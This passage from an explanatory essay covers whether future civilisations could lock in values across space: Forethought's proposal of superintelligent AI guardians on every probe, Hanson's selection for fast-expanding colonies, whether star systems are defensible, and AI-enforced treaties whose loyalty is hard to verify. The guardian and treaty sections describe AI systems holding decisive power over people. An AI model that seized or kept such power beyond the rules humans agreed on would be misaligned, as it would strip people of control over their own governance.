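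Finnveden and colleagues think a civilisation could expand without losing its values. To outlive the Sun, it would only need to settle a few neighbouring systems and accept communication delays of a few years. If it went farther, every expedition could carry an exact copy of its values and a fixed procedure for settling disagreements when separated branches met again. The branches could then act without orders from a central government. This arrangement would resemble Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code more than a government, but it could still be a singleton in his broad sense.

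Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes enforcing a much shorter code. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI guardian, which would keep a decisive military advantage over the colony the probe founded. The guardian would let the colonists govern themselves but stop them from seizing other people's star systems, creating astronomical suffering, or setting off a physical catastrophe that could spread at the speed of light. It would also prevent any new probe from leaving without a copy of the guardian.

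Identical guardians would share the same bugs, but Forethought acknowledges that using different designs also has a drawback. Suppose each design has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal flaw. A single design would carry a 0.1% chance that every guardian has the flaw, while a hundred designs would carry a 9.5% chance that at least one design is faulty. Variety would therefore make the galaxy less safe if a single rogue colony could destroy everything.

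The code might also be bad, and the guardians would make it very hard to escape. Forethought's researchers therefore want a long period of reflection before any probe leaves. They would probably oppose their own proposal unless there were strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only the agreed rules.

### Selection among colonies

If colonies developed different values, the colonies that spread fastest would come to dominate the edge of the settled region. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out what behaviour this would favour.

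In his model, a probe lands in an empty star system and builds a colony, which later launches more probes. If a colony launches *N* probes and one in *A* survives the journey, it founds *N/A* new colonies on average. If this number were above one at the leading edge, some colonists could launch earlier or send their probes farther and still increase in number. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. The front settles into a steady pattern only when *N/A* equals one. Colonies at the front then grow rapidly, but put so many resources into speed that each one only replaces itself on average.

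A founder who wanted colonists to spend their resources on art, prayer or comfort would not consider the result a success. But Hanson assumes in his model that colonists' values vary or change, that colonies make their own decisions, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems. A singleton might prevent all three conditions. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during "a crucial era".

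The length of each journey matters too. In Hanson's model, colonists travel fairly short distances, so selection acts over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that long-range settlement would involve only a few generations. Probes that travelled 10 light-years at a time would need 10,000 generations to cross the galaxy. If each generation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing its values, only about one line of descent in 22,000 would reach the far side unchanged. With journeys of 10,000 light-years and the same risk per generation, 99% would reach it unchanged.

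Selection for speed may also leave room for other values. On the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Carl Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations. The Locusts care only about expanding, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. Assadi credits Shulman with an early version of the argument that groups like the Eudaimonians could compete hard at first and pursue their real goals once they were safe. This would work only if they were willing to postpone most of the benefits for a very long time and their territory eventually became safe.

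### Star systems that nobody can conquer

A reader of MacAskill's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a Forethought summary of his paper, asked whether natural selection would continue among several immortal institutions with conflicting values. That depends partly on whether they could conquer one another. MacAskill argues that if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled them first could hold them indefinitely. The distribution of power might then stay fixed even without a singleton.

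Wiblin (2026) presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two technologically mature galaxies. An attacker that combined the power of a whole galaxy's stars into one laser could destroy the Earth in about a thousandth of a second. But the Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away, so an attacker there would aim using information 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then, a settlement that kept changing course could be almost anywhere.

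Self-steering projectiles could find such a settlement, but even at 90% of the speed of light they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch. A small push from a defender's laser could also make them miss. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), explains that invasion ships would need to carry braking fuel all the way from home, and that slowing down would make them highly visible for thousands of years.

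Readers of Wiblin's transcript objected that an attacker with a billion-year lead might win by numbers, and that future weapons may be nothing like the ones we can imagine. Even if galaxies are safe from one another, star systems within a galaxy may not be, because neighbouring stars are only a few light-years apart and an attacker's information would be a few years old instead of millions.

Defences strong enough to stop a singleton from conquering a distant star system would also stop it from recapturing a colony that rebelled. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where distance may have protected hunter-gatherers from farming peoples until ships improved. Distance might also help a breakaway colony stay independent.

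Several powers could also preserve an order by agreement. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build their armies and police forces from AI systems that would enforce a treaty between them. Each side would have to verify that the other's systems were loyal to the treaty, and the Underhanded C Contest shows how hard that could be. If both sides could do this, the treaty might last as long as the constitution of a world government, even though neither country ruled the other.

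### Alien civilisations

Aliens are the only rivals that a power on Earth could not suppress in advance. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson expects competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues cite modelling in which humanity's descendants probably first see another civilisation billions of years from now. These estimates make a singleton less likely to last billions of years but hardly affect its chance of lasting a million.

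A singleton that had banned space settlement would be at a great disadvantage if it met aliens who had kept expanding. One that had filled its own galaxy might be almost impossible to remove, if Millidge is right that defence has the advantage. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies permanently out of reach. A power that controlled such a group of galaxies by then would never meet an outside rival again.
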